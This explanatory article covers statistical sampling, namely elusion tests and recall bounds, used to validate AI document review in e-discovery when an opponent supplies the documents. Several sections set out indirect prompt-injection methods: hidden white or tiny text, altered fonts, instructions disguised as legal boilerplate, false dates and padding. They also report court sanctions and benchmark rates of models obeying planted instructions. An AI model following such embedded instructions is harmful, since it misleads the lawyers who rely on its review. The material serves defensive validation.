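# Using e-discovery sampling to validate AI review of documents supplied by an adversary

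## What is AI document review, and what changes when an opponent supplies the documents?

Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its emails, files, chat messages and other electronic records for material the other side has requested, and hands over what it finds. Document review is the work of deciding whether each document is relevant to the dispute. People traditionally did this by reading the documents themselves, but increasingly a large language model compares each document with a written description of what counts as relevant, and people check a sample of its decisions.

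Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, use "document" to mean any unit of electronic material that a party might have to hand over, including a text message. They also distinguish "responsive" documents, which answer a formal request, from "relevant" ones, which bear on the matter in dispute, though many lawyers treat the two words as synonyms. A party reviewing what its opponent sent has no request to answer, so it looks for relevant documents.

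### From human readers to language models

People no longer do the first reading because there are too many documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that Netflix handed over almost 15 million pages in one antitrust case, and that a collection of 322,524 documents in a Kansas case cost $791,700 from start to finish, or about $2.45 each. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, a company that sells review software. At the Kansas price, a collection of 500,000 documents, which is not especially large, would cost about $1.2 million. Most of the money is spent on reading. A 2012 RAND survey put review at 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, compared with 8% for collecting them.

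Lawyers first narrowed the collection with keyword searches and read only the documents that matched. David Blair and M. E. Maron tested this in 1985, and Grossman and Cormack still treat the result as the field's basic warning. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. They probably overestimated because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which made the search look successful, even though the documents a search returns give very little idea of the ones it missed.

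Human reviewers who read every document also miss relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack report estimates from their earlier work in which reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%.

Technology-assisted review (TAR), which a federal court in New York first approved in 2012, replaced the keyword list with a trained classifier. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), a handbook that more than fifty practitioners helped draft, describe the process. People label some documents as relevant or not. The software learns which words and other features tend to go with each label, then ranks or sorts the unread documents. In the older version, TAR 1.0, a team labels a training set (typically 400 to 2,000 documents), checks the classifier against a separate random sample called a control set, freezes it, and applies it to the whole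 collection. In TAR 2.0, training continues throughout the review. The software keeps giving reviewers the documents it ranks highest, learns from each label, and re-ranks the rest until relevant documents become scarce. Either way, no person will read the large remainder that the software has ranked low.

A language model can start reviewing documents without labelled examples. In the workflow Ahmadia and colleagues describe, a lawyer writes a prompt much like the protocol a human review team would receive, stating what the case concerns and what counts as relevant. The model processes the prompt with the text of a document and returns a decision, often with a supporting quotation and a short rationale. The team tries the prompt on a small set, revises it where the model and the experts disagree, tests it on a random sample of around 1,000 documents, and then runs it on all of them. In one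 comparison, the model found 96% of the relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%, but these figures need some discounting because the study was Relativity's own.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California case of mid-2026, LinkedIn told its opponents that it had used no training set and that a generative AI tool was making the final decisions on which documents to hand over. The judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and saw no need for special scrutiny, according to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. By contrast, ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes an agreed protocol in another case that governs generative AI as its own category of review.

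It may well be right to treat a language model as one more classifier when judging whether a review was adequate, but not when assessing security. A TAR classifier turns a document into features and computes a score, so a sentence in the document such as "classify this as not relevant" is just a few more words to weigh. A language model receives the lawyer's instructions and the document as a single text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the lawyer's instructions.

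### Counting what a review found and what it missed

Suppose an opponent supplies 500,000 documents. The model marks 50,000 of them relevant, 40,000 correctly, and marks the other 450,000 not relevant. Those 450,000 are the discard pile, and people will read only a sample of them. M is the number of relevant documents in the discard pile.

| | Truly relevant | Truly not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
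| Model marked relevant | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Model marked not relevant (discard pile) | M (unknown) | 450,000 − M | 450,000 |
| Total | 40,000 + M | 460,000 − M | 500,000 |

The top row is the easy one, since lawyers will normally read the documents the model picked out. The bottom row is where the uncertainty sits. Reviewers use four ratios to describe the table:

- **Precision** is the share of the documents marked relevant that are relevant: 40,000 / 50,000, or 80%.
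- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the review found: 40,000 / (40,000 + M).
- **Elusion** is the share of the discard pile that is in fact relevant: M / 450,000.
- **Prevalence**, which practitioners also call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant: (40,000 + M) / 500,000, so at least 8%.

Only precision can be calculated. The other three measures depend on M, and reviewers can know M exactly only by reading the whole discard pile, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

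A review with low elusion can still miss a large share of the relevant documents. If M were 10,000, elusion would be 2.2%, but recall would be 80%, meaning the review had missed one relevant document in five. Elusion is a share of the discard pile, while recall is a share of the relevant documents. When the discard pile is much larger than the set of relevant documents, a tiny percentage of the pile can be a large percentage of that set. Ahmadia and colleagues call treating elusion as the inverse of recall a common error, and give a case in which elusion is 5% and recall is 55%.

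Lawyers therefore run an elusion test, in which people called assessors read a random sample of the discard pile and label each document as relevant or not. In the running example, the assessors read 1,500 documents and find none relevant. Everyone treats their labels as the truth, even though human reviewers miss many relevant documents. This result puts an upper limit on M of roughly 900 documents at 95% confidence, but it does not show that M is zero. If M were 900, recall would still be about 98%, and in an ordinary lawsuit the team would be comfortable stopping there.

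### Whose review, and who needs convincing

E-discovery sampling developed around a dispute between the party that owns the documents and its opponent. The owner reviews the documents and hands over what it judges relevant. The opponent never sees the rest and suspects that it contains good evidence, while the owner answers that its process was sound and that it knows its own records best. According to EDRM/Duke Law, parties rarely offered statistics to settle such arguments before technology-assisted review (TAR). They began to do so when the technology was new, mainly to reassure judges and opponents. Courts still do not always require statistics. In *Schulte*, the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates (the estimated share of discarded documents that are relevant) because the plaintiffs could point to no specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over.

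When an opponent supplies the documents, the reviewing party might receive 500,000 that it did not write or choose, and it runs the model to find the ones that matter. This is already ordinary practice. In 2019 EDRM/Duke Law wrote that requesting parties increasingly used TAR on what they received, for instance to find the useful part of a "data dump", and that this caused very little controversy over disclosure. The supplying party has no claim to a complete search of documents it already owns, so the reviewing party usually has to satisfy only itself. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* describes an exception, a 2026 Connecticut case in which the court held that the way an expert's team had narrowed a large production was open to discovery, though the two sides disagreed about whether the team had used AI prompts or only search terms.

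A party reviewing its opponent's documents is in some respects better placed to check the AI's work than one challenging an opponent's review of its own records. It holds all the discarded documents and can sample as many as it can afford, while the challenger has to ask a judge for an estimate of what the review missed. It also has no motive to fool itself. A party reviewing its own records may be content to miss the damaging ones, and validation is partly there to keep it honest.

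When an opponent supplies the documents, the reviewing party can no longer assume that they were written without a classifier in mind. If a classifier misreads an email that an employee wrote in 2019, the cause is ordinary, such as odd vocabulary, bad scanning or too little text, and nobody chose which emails would be misread. A supplying party that expects its opponent to use a language model can choose where the errors occur. It may have written the documents, it selects which ones to send (within whatever the rules and the court allow), it often controls the file format, and it can pad the set with extra material.

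A recall figure is also less reassuring when an opponent supplies the documents. The Federal Rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and EDRM/Duke Law report that recall of 75% to 85% has been a good balance in many cases. In their worked example, the review misses 4,000 of 20,000 relevant documents, which they accept. That loss is tolerable if the missed documents resemble those the review found, because most of their content will also appear elsewhere. If the opponent chose which documents would be missed, there is no reason to expect that resemblance. The guidelines rightly call for lawyers to consider how important the missed documents in a validation sample are, as well as how many there are, but this helps only with documents that are in the sample.

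### Planted content

Planted content is text or formatting that someone puts in a document to change what a model concludes. It may be a false statement, such as an invented date in a memo, or an instruction that the model may obey, which is called a prompt injection. Security researchers call a prompt injection indirect when it arrives, as it does here, in material the model was given to read rather than in the user's request. For example, someone could use white text on a white page to instruct any AI reader to mark the document not relevant.

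*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) explains that a false statement can mislead any reader, human or machine, whereas an embedded instruction works only on the model. This difference matters for defence because tools that look for instructions will find nothing in a document that contains only false statements.

This attack may be rare in real lawsuits, since most of what a company hands over is old business correspondence, and doctoring it would be tampering with evidence. Still, people have begun to try the technique on courts. Bush and Gray (2026) report what appears to be the first American sanction for it, in August 2026, against a litigant who hid white-on-white instructions in his motions. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* reports one judge's warning that an adversary could hide similar instructions in its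 production to target opposing counsel's AI tools. (Thomson Reuters sells such a tool, which it says resists the attack.) These reports are reason to take the threat seriously now, but they do not show that it is common.

### The same problem outside the courtroom

Litigation is only one place where a model reads what an interested party wrote.

Contract review is the closest parallel to reviewing documents supplied by an opponent. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) considers a model that answers questions about contracts, such as whether one includes a service-level agreement, when the counterparty drafted the text and may want a particular answer. The attacks were constructed for the study because few examples from real use had been documented.

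Police and forensic examiners face a more severe version of this problem. The owner of a seized phone or laptop controlled everything on it before the seizure, and the examiner must read it closely. Breitinger and colleagues therefore treat all the evidence as adversarial by definition.

A grant applicant wants a high score and may know that an AI system will help assign it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists white text, PDF metadata, hidden comment fields and lookalike characters among the places where an applicant could put instructions. Authors who submit manuscripts to journals and conferences can do the same when reviewers paste the PDF into a language model. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) examines this situation.

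These settings differ in the number of adversaries and the number of documents each one supplies, and both affect sampling. A lawsuit or a seized laptop involves one adversary and many documents, so the adversary can spread its effort or concentrate it, and can surround a few planted documents with any amount of innocent filler. A funding agency or a journal deals with many adversaries who each send one document and mostly do not coordinate. A single contract leaves nothing to sample. E-discovery methods fit most naturally when one adversary supplies many documents, as in the running example.

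### What a clean sample might be worth

A decision is steered if the model would have decided differently without the planted content. An opponent might steer a damaging email into the discard pile, or steer thousands of worthless documents into the relevant set so that the lawyers tire before they reach the good ones. The elusion test checks only for the first kind of steering. The test is promising for that kind because each relevant document that planted content moves into the discard pile adds one to M, and the sample of 1,500 puts an upper limit on M without anyone needing to know how the attack works.

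We first need to settle whether sampling can bound steering when the opponent chose every document and may have planned for the test, and then what limits that bound. A ceiling of 900 missed documents out of 450,000 is a good result for a party worried about ordinary error, but it is much less reassuring if the opponent needed to hide only five.

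## How does planted content steer a reviewing model, and how often does it succeed?

Planted instructions can work because a language model has no reliable way to separate trusted instructions from outside text, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). Review software usually starts by extracting the text from a file, which keeps the characters but drops most of the formatting, so white text on a white page ends up looking like the rest. The software then joins the extracted text to the lawyer's instructions, often with a marker to show where the document starts, and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The model answers by predicting what should come next, and training has made it likely to comply with requests, including those inside the document.

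Developers also train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of anything in a document, and the marker helps with that. But models learn this only as a tendency, and the software does not enforce it. Some planted content does not depend on this weakness.

### Four kinds of planted content

**Hidden instructions** are the best-known kind of planted content. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to hide text in a PDF, which are matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to a point or less, placing it outside the visible page, or putting it on a layer that text extraction picks up but the screen does not show. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a subtler method, in which an altered font displays a harmless copyright notice while the underlying character codes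 spell out an instruction. Such a document has no suspicious white space, and the perception gap (the difference between what a person sees and what the model reads) can also deceive the people who check a sample.

**Visible instructions in ordinary legal wording** don't need to be hidden, because business documents are already full of text that tells readers what to do, such as email footers that ask unintended recipients to delete the message. An opponent could write a confidentiality legend or routing note that also tells the reader how to classify the document. Most people would skim past it, and the opponent could plausibly call it boilerplate. Once software has reduced a page to plain text, the model may be unable to distinguish hidden words from visible ones, so there is little reason to expect visible instructions to be less effective than hidden ones. However, none of the studies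 discussed below measured visible instructions separately.

**False statements** mislead the model about a document without giving it instructions. A memo might carry an invented date that puts it outside the period in dispute, or a heading that assigns it to an unrelated project. The model then does what the lawyer asked but reaches the wrong answer because the evidence is false. False statements may be visible or hidden. Zhang and colleagues looked only for hidden text in résumés, so their study does not measure how often applicants make false claims in visible text.

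**Padding** changes the balance of a document and need not state anything false. Someone can stuff a worthless document with the names and terms that matter in the case, or bury one damaging paragraph in pages of routine material. Website owners used keyword stuffing to manipulate early search engines, long before language models.

### The court incidents of 2026

The American sanction mentioned earlier came in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott used white, 3-point text in a July filing to instruct any AI system that read it to agree with the filing. Bush and Gray report that Judge Walter Spader noticed some unusual white space while reading the docket on paper.

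*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's order at length. Elliott hid more text after the court had specifically warned against it, and again on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said the first instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were jokes. The judge did not believe this. He took away Elliott's permission to file electronically but let the case continue. He also wrote that Elliott had been free to address anyone's use of AI in plain, visible words, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose. He was discussing court filings, not evidence, but an opponent might conclude that a visible instruction is safer.

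In an ordinary Brazilian labour claim for unpaid wages and overtime, worth about R$842,500, the initial petition contained white text on a white background. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the text as a direction to the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it, whatever other instructions the AI had. Galileu, an AI tool developed by another Brazilian labour court, identified the attempt while processing the petition, according to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). In a ruling on 12 May 2026, a labour court judge in Parauapebas, Pará, fined the two lawyers about $16,000, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. An article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso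 branch of Brazil's bar association, calls the ruling the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

Neither case shows a model being steered. The Connecticut court does not use AI to review filings, so no model there processed Elliott's text, and the Brazilian tool raised an alarm. 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden text, replied that it had noticed and ignored it. This was a single informal trial, with no comparison against a copy of the motion without the hidden text.

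Brazilian courts have since dealt with more attempts. In June a judge in Paraíba fined one lawyer R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). The Supreme Court reached its first case in September. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed it on anguish, while Justice Zanin denied using AI to prepare votes (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026). On 1 October Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported that Justice Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 in a case where the client was accused over the 8 January attacks. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, treats hidden prompts as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud.

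These cases came to light because a person or a system noticed the planted text. An instruction that worked would produce a plausible decision and give no obvious reason to examine the file. The court record therefore shows that people try this, but it would contain few of the successful attempts.

### How common planted content is

Two large studies have counted real-world cases of planted content, one on web pages and one in résumés. Neither covered documents that one litigant supplied to another.

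Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 instances in the crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387, but those additional instances cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

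Most of this text had little to do with changing a judgement. The largest group was meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by making them output random numbers. Other large groups were meant to stop AI companies from reusing content or to expose bots. About 1,500 instances were meant to promote a product, source or person, which is closer to what a litigant would want, and 48 of those promoted job candidates. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of instances, and at least 87% of instances were invisible to an ordinary visitor. A search for known English phrases will miss unusual wording, and it cannot find false statements.

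The résumé study is closer to document review, because applicants want a particular decision from the reader. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. The detector looked for text invisible to a person, then used a language model to assess whether the hiding seemed deliberate. Manual checks put its precision at 86%, so about 1,750 of the flagged résumés would be real cases.

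More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instruction. Instead, applicants had hidden text listing skills, extra experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The study's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or seven in every 10,000, contained a hidden instruction. Some of the hidden text dated from 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, so it was presumably meant to fool keyword matching. In the longer-running of the study's two datasets, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and that applicants later stopped for fear of being caught.

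Applicants may prefer false statements to instructions because false statements work better. Zhang and colleagues point out that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. An instruction fits none of these fields, so it may be lost at that stage, while a false skill goes into the right one. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not test whether any of the hidden text changed a hiring decision. Something similar could happen in document review when software extracts dates, authors or topics before the model decides on relevance.

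Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound, which is only partly right. About one flag in seven was false, which lowers the true figure, but the detector also missed some résumés, which raises it. To look for misses, they examined 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both their main detector and a second one had passed as clean, and found no hidden text. This is a small elusion test, and a weak one. Finding none in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 1,800 missed cases among the 61,151, about twice the 878 that the two detectors flagged in that part of the data.

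The 1% figure for résumés also can't predict how many documents in a lawsuit are doctored. It is an average over many thousands of applicants who made separate choices, while in a lawsuit a single opponent decides. In a collection of 500,000 documents, 1% would be 5,000, but the actual number could be zero, five or 50,000.

### How often it works

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they had found on the web could change a model's behaviour. They took 100 distinct instructions, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. They read every output to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

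The models seldom followed the planted instructions. The small open models complied in 4.2% of runs, the large open ones in 1.2%, and the medium-sized open models and the closed commercial ones in 0.6%. When the models received plain text, the overall rate was 3.9%, and the rate for small models reached 8%, or 24 of 300 runs. When the page's HTML code was included, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that a piece of text is hidden or sits in a comment, and plain text removes those clues. Part of that drop is illusory, however, because the longer formats exceeded some models' input limits, and those runs failed before the model could follow any instruction. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it.

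These rates are probably weak evidence of how often well-aimed attacks succeed. Most of the instructions were crude, and many were written to produce output that would stand out in a document review. If a model returned random numbers where the software expected "relevant" or "not relevant", the software could reject the answer and alert someone. A litigant would ask for a wrong answer in the expected format, which that check would not catch.

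Li and colleagues tested that kind of request in a May 2026 benchmark. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, first as written and then with one hidden instruction at the start asking for a positive review. Among the papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many scored higher the second time.

| Share of low-scoring papers whose score rose | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
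|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

The GPT-5 models resisted planted content much better than most other models. Across the three conferences, GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% of the low-scoring papers and raised only 1.8% to 8 or above, which Li and colleagues treat as the level for acceptance. Gemini-3-Flash raised 71% of its low-scoring papers to that level. Claude-Haiku-4.5, which is made by a different company, was about as resistant as the GPT-5 models.

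Even the low figures may overstate the effect of the instruction. A model can score the same paper slightly differently on a second reading, and papers chosen for their low first scores will tend to score higher the next time. Li and colleagues set the models to vary as little as possible, but they did not test harmless text in place of the instruction, so some of GPT-5.4's 9.5% may be ordinary variation. The same doubt applies to their finding that reviews became less critical. GPT-5.4 listed fewer weaknesses for about a third of papers after the injection, but that count can easily change by one between readings. Ordinary variation could not explain a jump to acceptance level in 71% of papers.

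The models in the benchmark are mostly small and cheap, and the newest dates from May 2026, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models now available. They may be a better guide to document review, where a party with 500,000 documents to process has good reason to choose a cheap model.

An older study, *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025), used a task much closer to relevance review. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B scored how well short passages answered a search query, from 0 to 3. When the researchers stuffed random passages or scrambled words with the query's terms, GPT-4o gave at most 1% of them a score of 2 or more. Llama-3.1 was usually resistant too, but when the keywords came at the end of scrambled words, it scored 22% of the passages 2 or more.

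Tamber and Lin's more alarming result came from inserting an unrelated sentence into relevant passages. They counted the attack as a success if the passage still scored highly. When the sentence came at the start, GPT-4o gave 98% of passages at least a 2. This is a weakness in a search engine, because an advertiser could attach a message to a good answer. In a lawsuit, however, a document with one relevant paragraph is relevant, so a high score is correct. The result suggests that adding a little unrelated text will not hide a relevant document, at least from GPT-4o. Llama-3.1 gave at least a 2 to only 60% of the same kind of passage, so padding may work better against weaker models. The passages were also short, and the study did not test whether a model would detect one relevant paragraph in a 200-page attachment.

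Almost all of this evidence concerns attempts to get a better score, whereas a litigant with something to hide wants a worse one. "Not relevant" is also the least surprising answer a model can give, since 450,000 of the 500,000 documents in the running example receive it. A model might resist upward and downward steering equally well, but these studies do not test that.

### Why the rates differ so much

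In the peer-review results, the success of planted content depended most on which model did the reviewing, and model size does not fully explain the differences. Claude-Haiku-4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller models in their families, yet both resisted planted content far better than Qwen3-235B, a large model. Training to distrust instructions in documents probably explains much of the difference, though Li and colleagues did not test the cause.

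Wording can matter almost as much. Li and colleagues tested five instructions on Gemini-3-Flash, using ICLR 2023 papers that the model had scored below 8. The weakest, which was only to avoid highlighting negatives, raised the scores of 37% of the papers. The strongest, which specified the score to give, raised the scores of all of them. This may be because a specific demand leaves the model less to interpret. If so, document review is an easy target, because the attacker needs only a one-word answer and already knows the options.

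Placement had a large effect too. The same instruction raised 73% of scores when placed at the top of the paper, 58% in the middle and 91% at the bottom. The model probably processes the bottom of the document last before it answers, which may explain why the instruction worked best there. Repeating the instruction did not help. It raised 58% of scores when it appeared once and 51% when it appeared nine times.

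The documents can change the success rate even when the model, wording and placement stay the same. When GPT-4o-mini was the reviewer, the same instruction worked on 92% of low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but 26% of those from ICLR 2025, although both sets used the same rating scale. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop. A success rate measured on a benchmark therefore may not hold for a new collection of documents.

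The success of false statements varies for other reasons. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few others were doing it, but stopped working once it became widespread. The effect faded because applicants compete for places in a ranking. Documents don't compete when a model judges each one on its own, so a false date could work just as well in the thousandth document as in the first.

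An average over wordings and placements therefore poorly predicts what a determined opponent would achieve. The opponent can test different versions on its own copies of the documents, using any model it can buy access to, and plant only the one that worked best. Its main handicap is that it usually has to guess which model the reviewing party will use, what instructions the lawyer will give it, and how the software will extract the text.

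## How do elusion tests and recall intervals work?

An elusion test counts the relevant documents in the discard pile regardless of how they got there, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

### The test step by step

The reviewing party first freezes the discard pile. It chooses a model, a prompt and any cut-off score, runs the review, and lists the documents that ended up in the pile (450,000 in the running example). The list must not change once labelling begins, because the calculation assumes that the pile is fixed and that the random draw is the only source of chance.

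A computer then draws 1,500 documents at random, never the same one twice. Every possible set of 1,500 must be equally likely, which gives each document a 1-in-300 chance of selection. Taking the first 1,500 on the list, or 1,500 that looked suspicious to a lawyer, would not work because nobody could calculate how likely such a sample was to miss the relevant documents.

Assessors then label the sample, preferably without knowing what the model decided. Assessors who receive only discards know that the model rejected all of them. Grossman and Cormack cite evidence that this kind of knowledge influences reviewers whatever their motives, and recommend shuffling the discards with documents from the marked set and concealing which is which.

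Last, the team counts the relevant documents in the sample and uses that count to calculate an upper bound for the whole pile. In the running example the count is zero, but a pile with 300 relevant documents would also give a count of zero about 37% of the time.

### From a count to an upper bound

Let q be the share of the discard pile that is relevant. One random draw misses the relevant documents with probability 1 − q, so n draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)^n. The upper bound is the largest q at which a clean sample would still have at least a 5% chance. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

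q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For a sample of 1,500, the exact bound is 0.1995%, or 898 of the 450,000 documents. Halving the bound requires labeling about twice as many documents.

This is a binomial calculation, which assumes that each document goes back into the pile before the next draw. Assessors don't label the same document twice, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution. If a pile of N documents contains M relevant ones, the chance that a sample of n misses them all is:

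C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The largest M that keeps this chance at 5% or more is 896. The binomial figure is slightly too high, which is the safe direction. The difference hardly matters with a pile this large, but it matters more when the sample is a big part of the pile. If the pile held only 3,000 documents, a clean sample of 1,500 would limit M to 4, while the binomial formula gives almost 6.

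When assessors do find relevant documents, the upper bound is the largest q at which a sample would have at least a 5% chance of containing that many or fewer. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). The table applies it to the running example, treating the 40,000 relevant documents already found as a known quantity.

| Relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 | Best single estimate of M | Upper bound on M (95% confidence) | Lowest recall compatible with that bound |
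|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 898 | 97.8% |
| 1 | 300 | 1,421 | 96.6% |
| 3 | 900 | 2,322 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 5,077 | 88.7% |

Finding three relevant documents in the sample, rather than none, makes the upper bound more than two and a half times as high. The best single estimate is then about equal to the upper bound for a sample with no relevant documents.

The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. M is fixed but unknown. If M were 898 or more, fewer than 5% of all possible samples would contain no relevant documents, so a team that follows the procedure has at most a 5% chance of drawing a sample that makes it set the bound too low. This does not mean that M has a 95% chance of being below 898. Calculating that chance would require an assumption, made before the test, about how many relevant documents the pile was likely to contain.

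### Why people have to sample the discards

A team cannot avoid this work by checking the marked documents very thoroughly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the marked set, however many there are, put no useful limit on what the review missed.

The proof compares two collections with the same documents, the same model decisions and the same true labels in the marked set. None of the discards is relevant in the first collection, and all of them are relevant in the second. A team that labels only marked documents sees the same labels in both cases, so any method it uses will give the same upper bound. The method has to be right about the second collection at least 95% of the time, so its bound must be 450,000, the size of the whole discard pile, at least 95% of the time. The text of the discards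 doesn't help unless the team assumes something about how text relates to relevance.

The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study mistook the high precision of their searches for a sign of high recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no cleverer way of choosing which discards to label can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor.

Teams that accept extra assumptions can get an estimate without a random sample. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, add up the classifier's own probabilities of relevance for the unread documents. If the classifier gives 1,000 documents a 10% chance each, the method estimates that 100 of them are relevant. The estimate is accurate only if those probabilities are, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary assumptions rarely hold exactly. The method is a particularly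 poor choice when an opponent supplied the documents, because planted content that steers a damaging email into the discard pile would probably lower the email's probability score as well. The estimate would then leave out the documents the team was worried about.

### From missed documents to recall

Calculating recall also requires the number of relevant documents that the review found. If lawyers have read all 50,000 marked documents and confirmed that 40,000 are relevant, a clean sample of the discards gives recall of at least 40,000 / (40,000 + 898), or 97.8%.

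The same clean sample is much weaker evidence of high recall when relevant documents are rare. If the review had found only 500 relevant documents and the discard pile were the same size, recall could be as low as 36%. In Grossman and Cormack's extreme example, 1% of a collection is relevant and a useless review marks every document not relevant, so elusion is only 1% but recall is zero.

Sometimes nobody has read all the marked documents, so the found count is uncertain too. The team then draws a second random sample, this time from the marked set. Let L be a lower bound on the number of relevant documents in the marked set, and U an upper bound on the number in the discard pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's two-pool bound is:

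recall ≥ L / (L + U)

L is the smallest number of relevant documents that would still give the marked-set sample a reasonable chance of containing as many as it did. U is the bound from the elusion test. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is no more than the sum of their error rates, so a team that wants 95% confidence in the recall figure can allow an error rate of 2.5% for each.

Suppose the assessors label 400 marked documents and find 320 relevant. The lower bound is then 75.7% of the marked set, or about 37,900 relevant documents. The discard sample contained no relevant documents, so at an error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, it gives an upper bound of about 1,105 missed relevant documents. Recall is therefore at least 37,900 / (37,900 + 1,105), or 97.2%, which is only about half a percentage point lower than if the found count were known exactly. If the discard sample had contained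 three relevant documents, the lower bound on recall would be 93.5%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the discard pile, so the team can assign most of its error allowance there. Allowing 4% for the discards and 1% for the marked set raises the clean-sample floor from 97.2% to 97.5%. The team must fix the split before it sees any labels. Otherwise, it could choose whichever split gave the best result.

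Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, simulated reviews of five million documents. In the cases he tried, taking about 20% of the assessors' labels from the marked set and 80% from the discards gave a recall interval close to the narrowest possible. This split also makes the estimate of precision rougher.

### Why the usual margin of error fails

Many teams skip the exact calculation and use the margin of error from opinion polls. If p is the share of relevant documents in a sample of n documents, the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula works well when p is near one half but badly when p is near zero, as elusion normally is.

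In the running example p is zero, so the margin is also zero, and the formula gives a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. If the sample contains three relevant documents, a one-sided version gives an upper bound of about 1,750 missed documents, while the exact bound is 2,322. The formula underestimates the uncertainty because it calculates the spread from the few relevant documents that turned up. Its interval also extends equally in both directions, although M could be far above a small estimate but cannot be far below it.

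Webber measured the error by simulating reviews that resembled those in the 2008 and 2009 legal tasks at TREC, a conference where research teams test their search methods on shared collections. He drew 1,000 samples from each simulated review and checked how often the interval contained the true recall. Intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 86% of the time on average, and for some reviews the rate was far lower. In the official 2009 results, the formula would have given one team an upper limit of 107% recall, although the team had missed several documents that the organisers knew were relevant.

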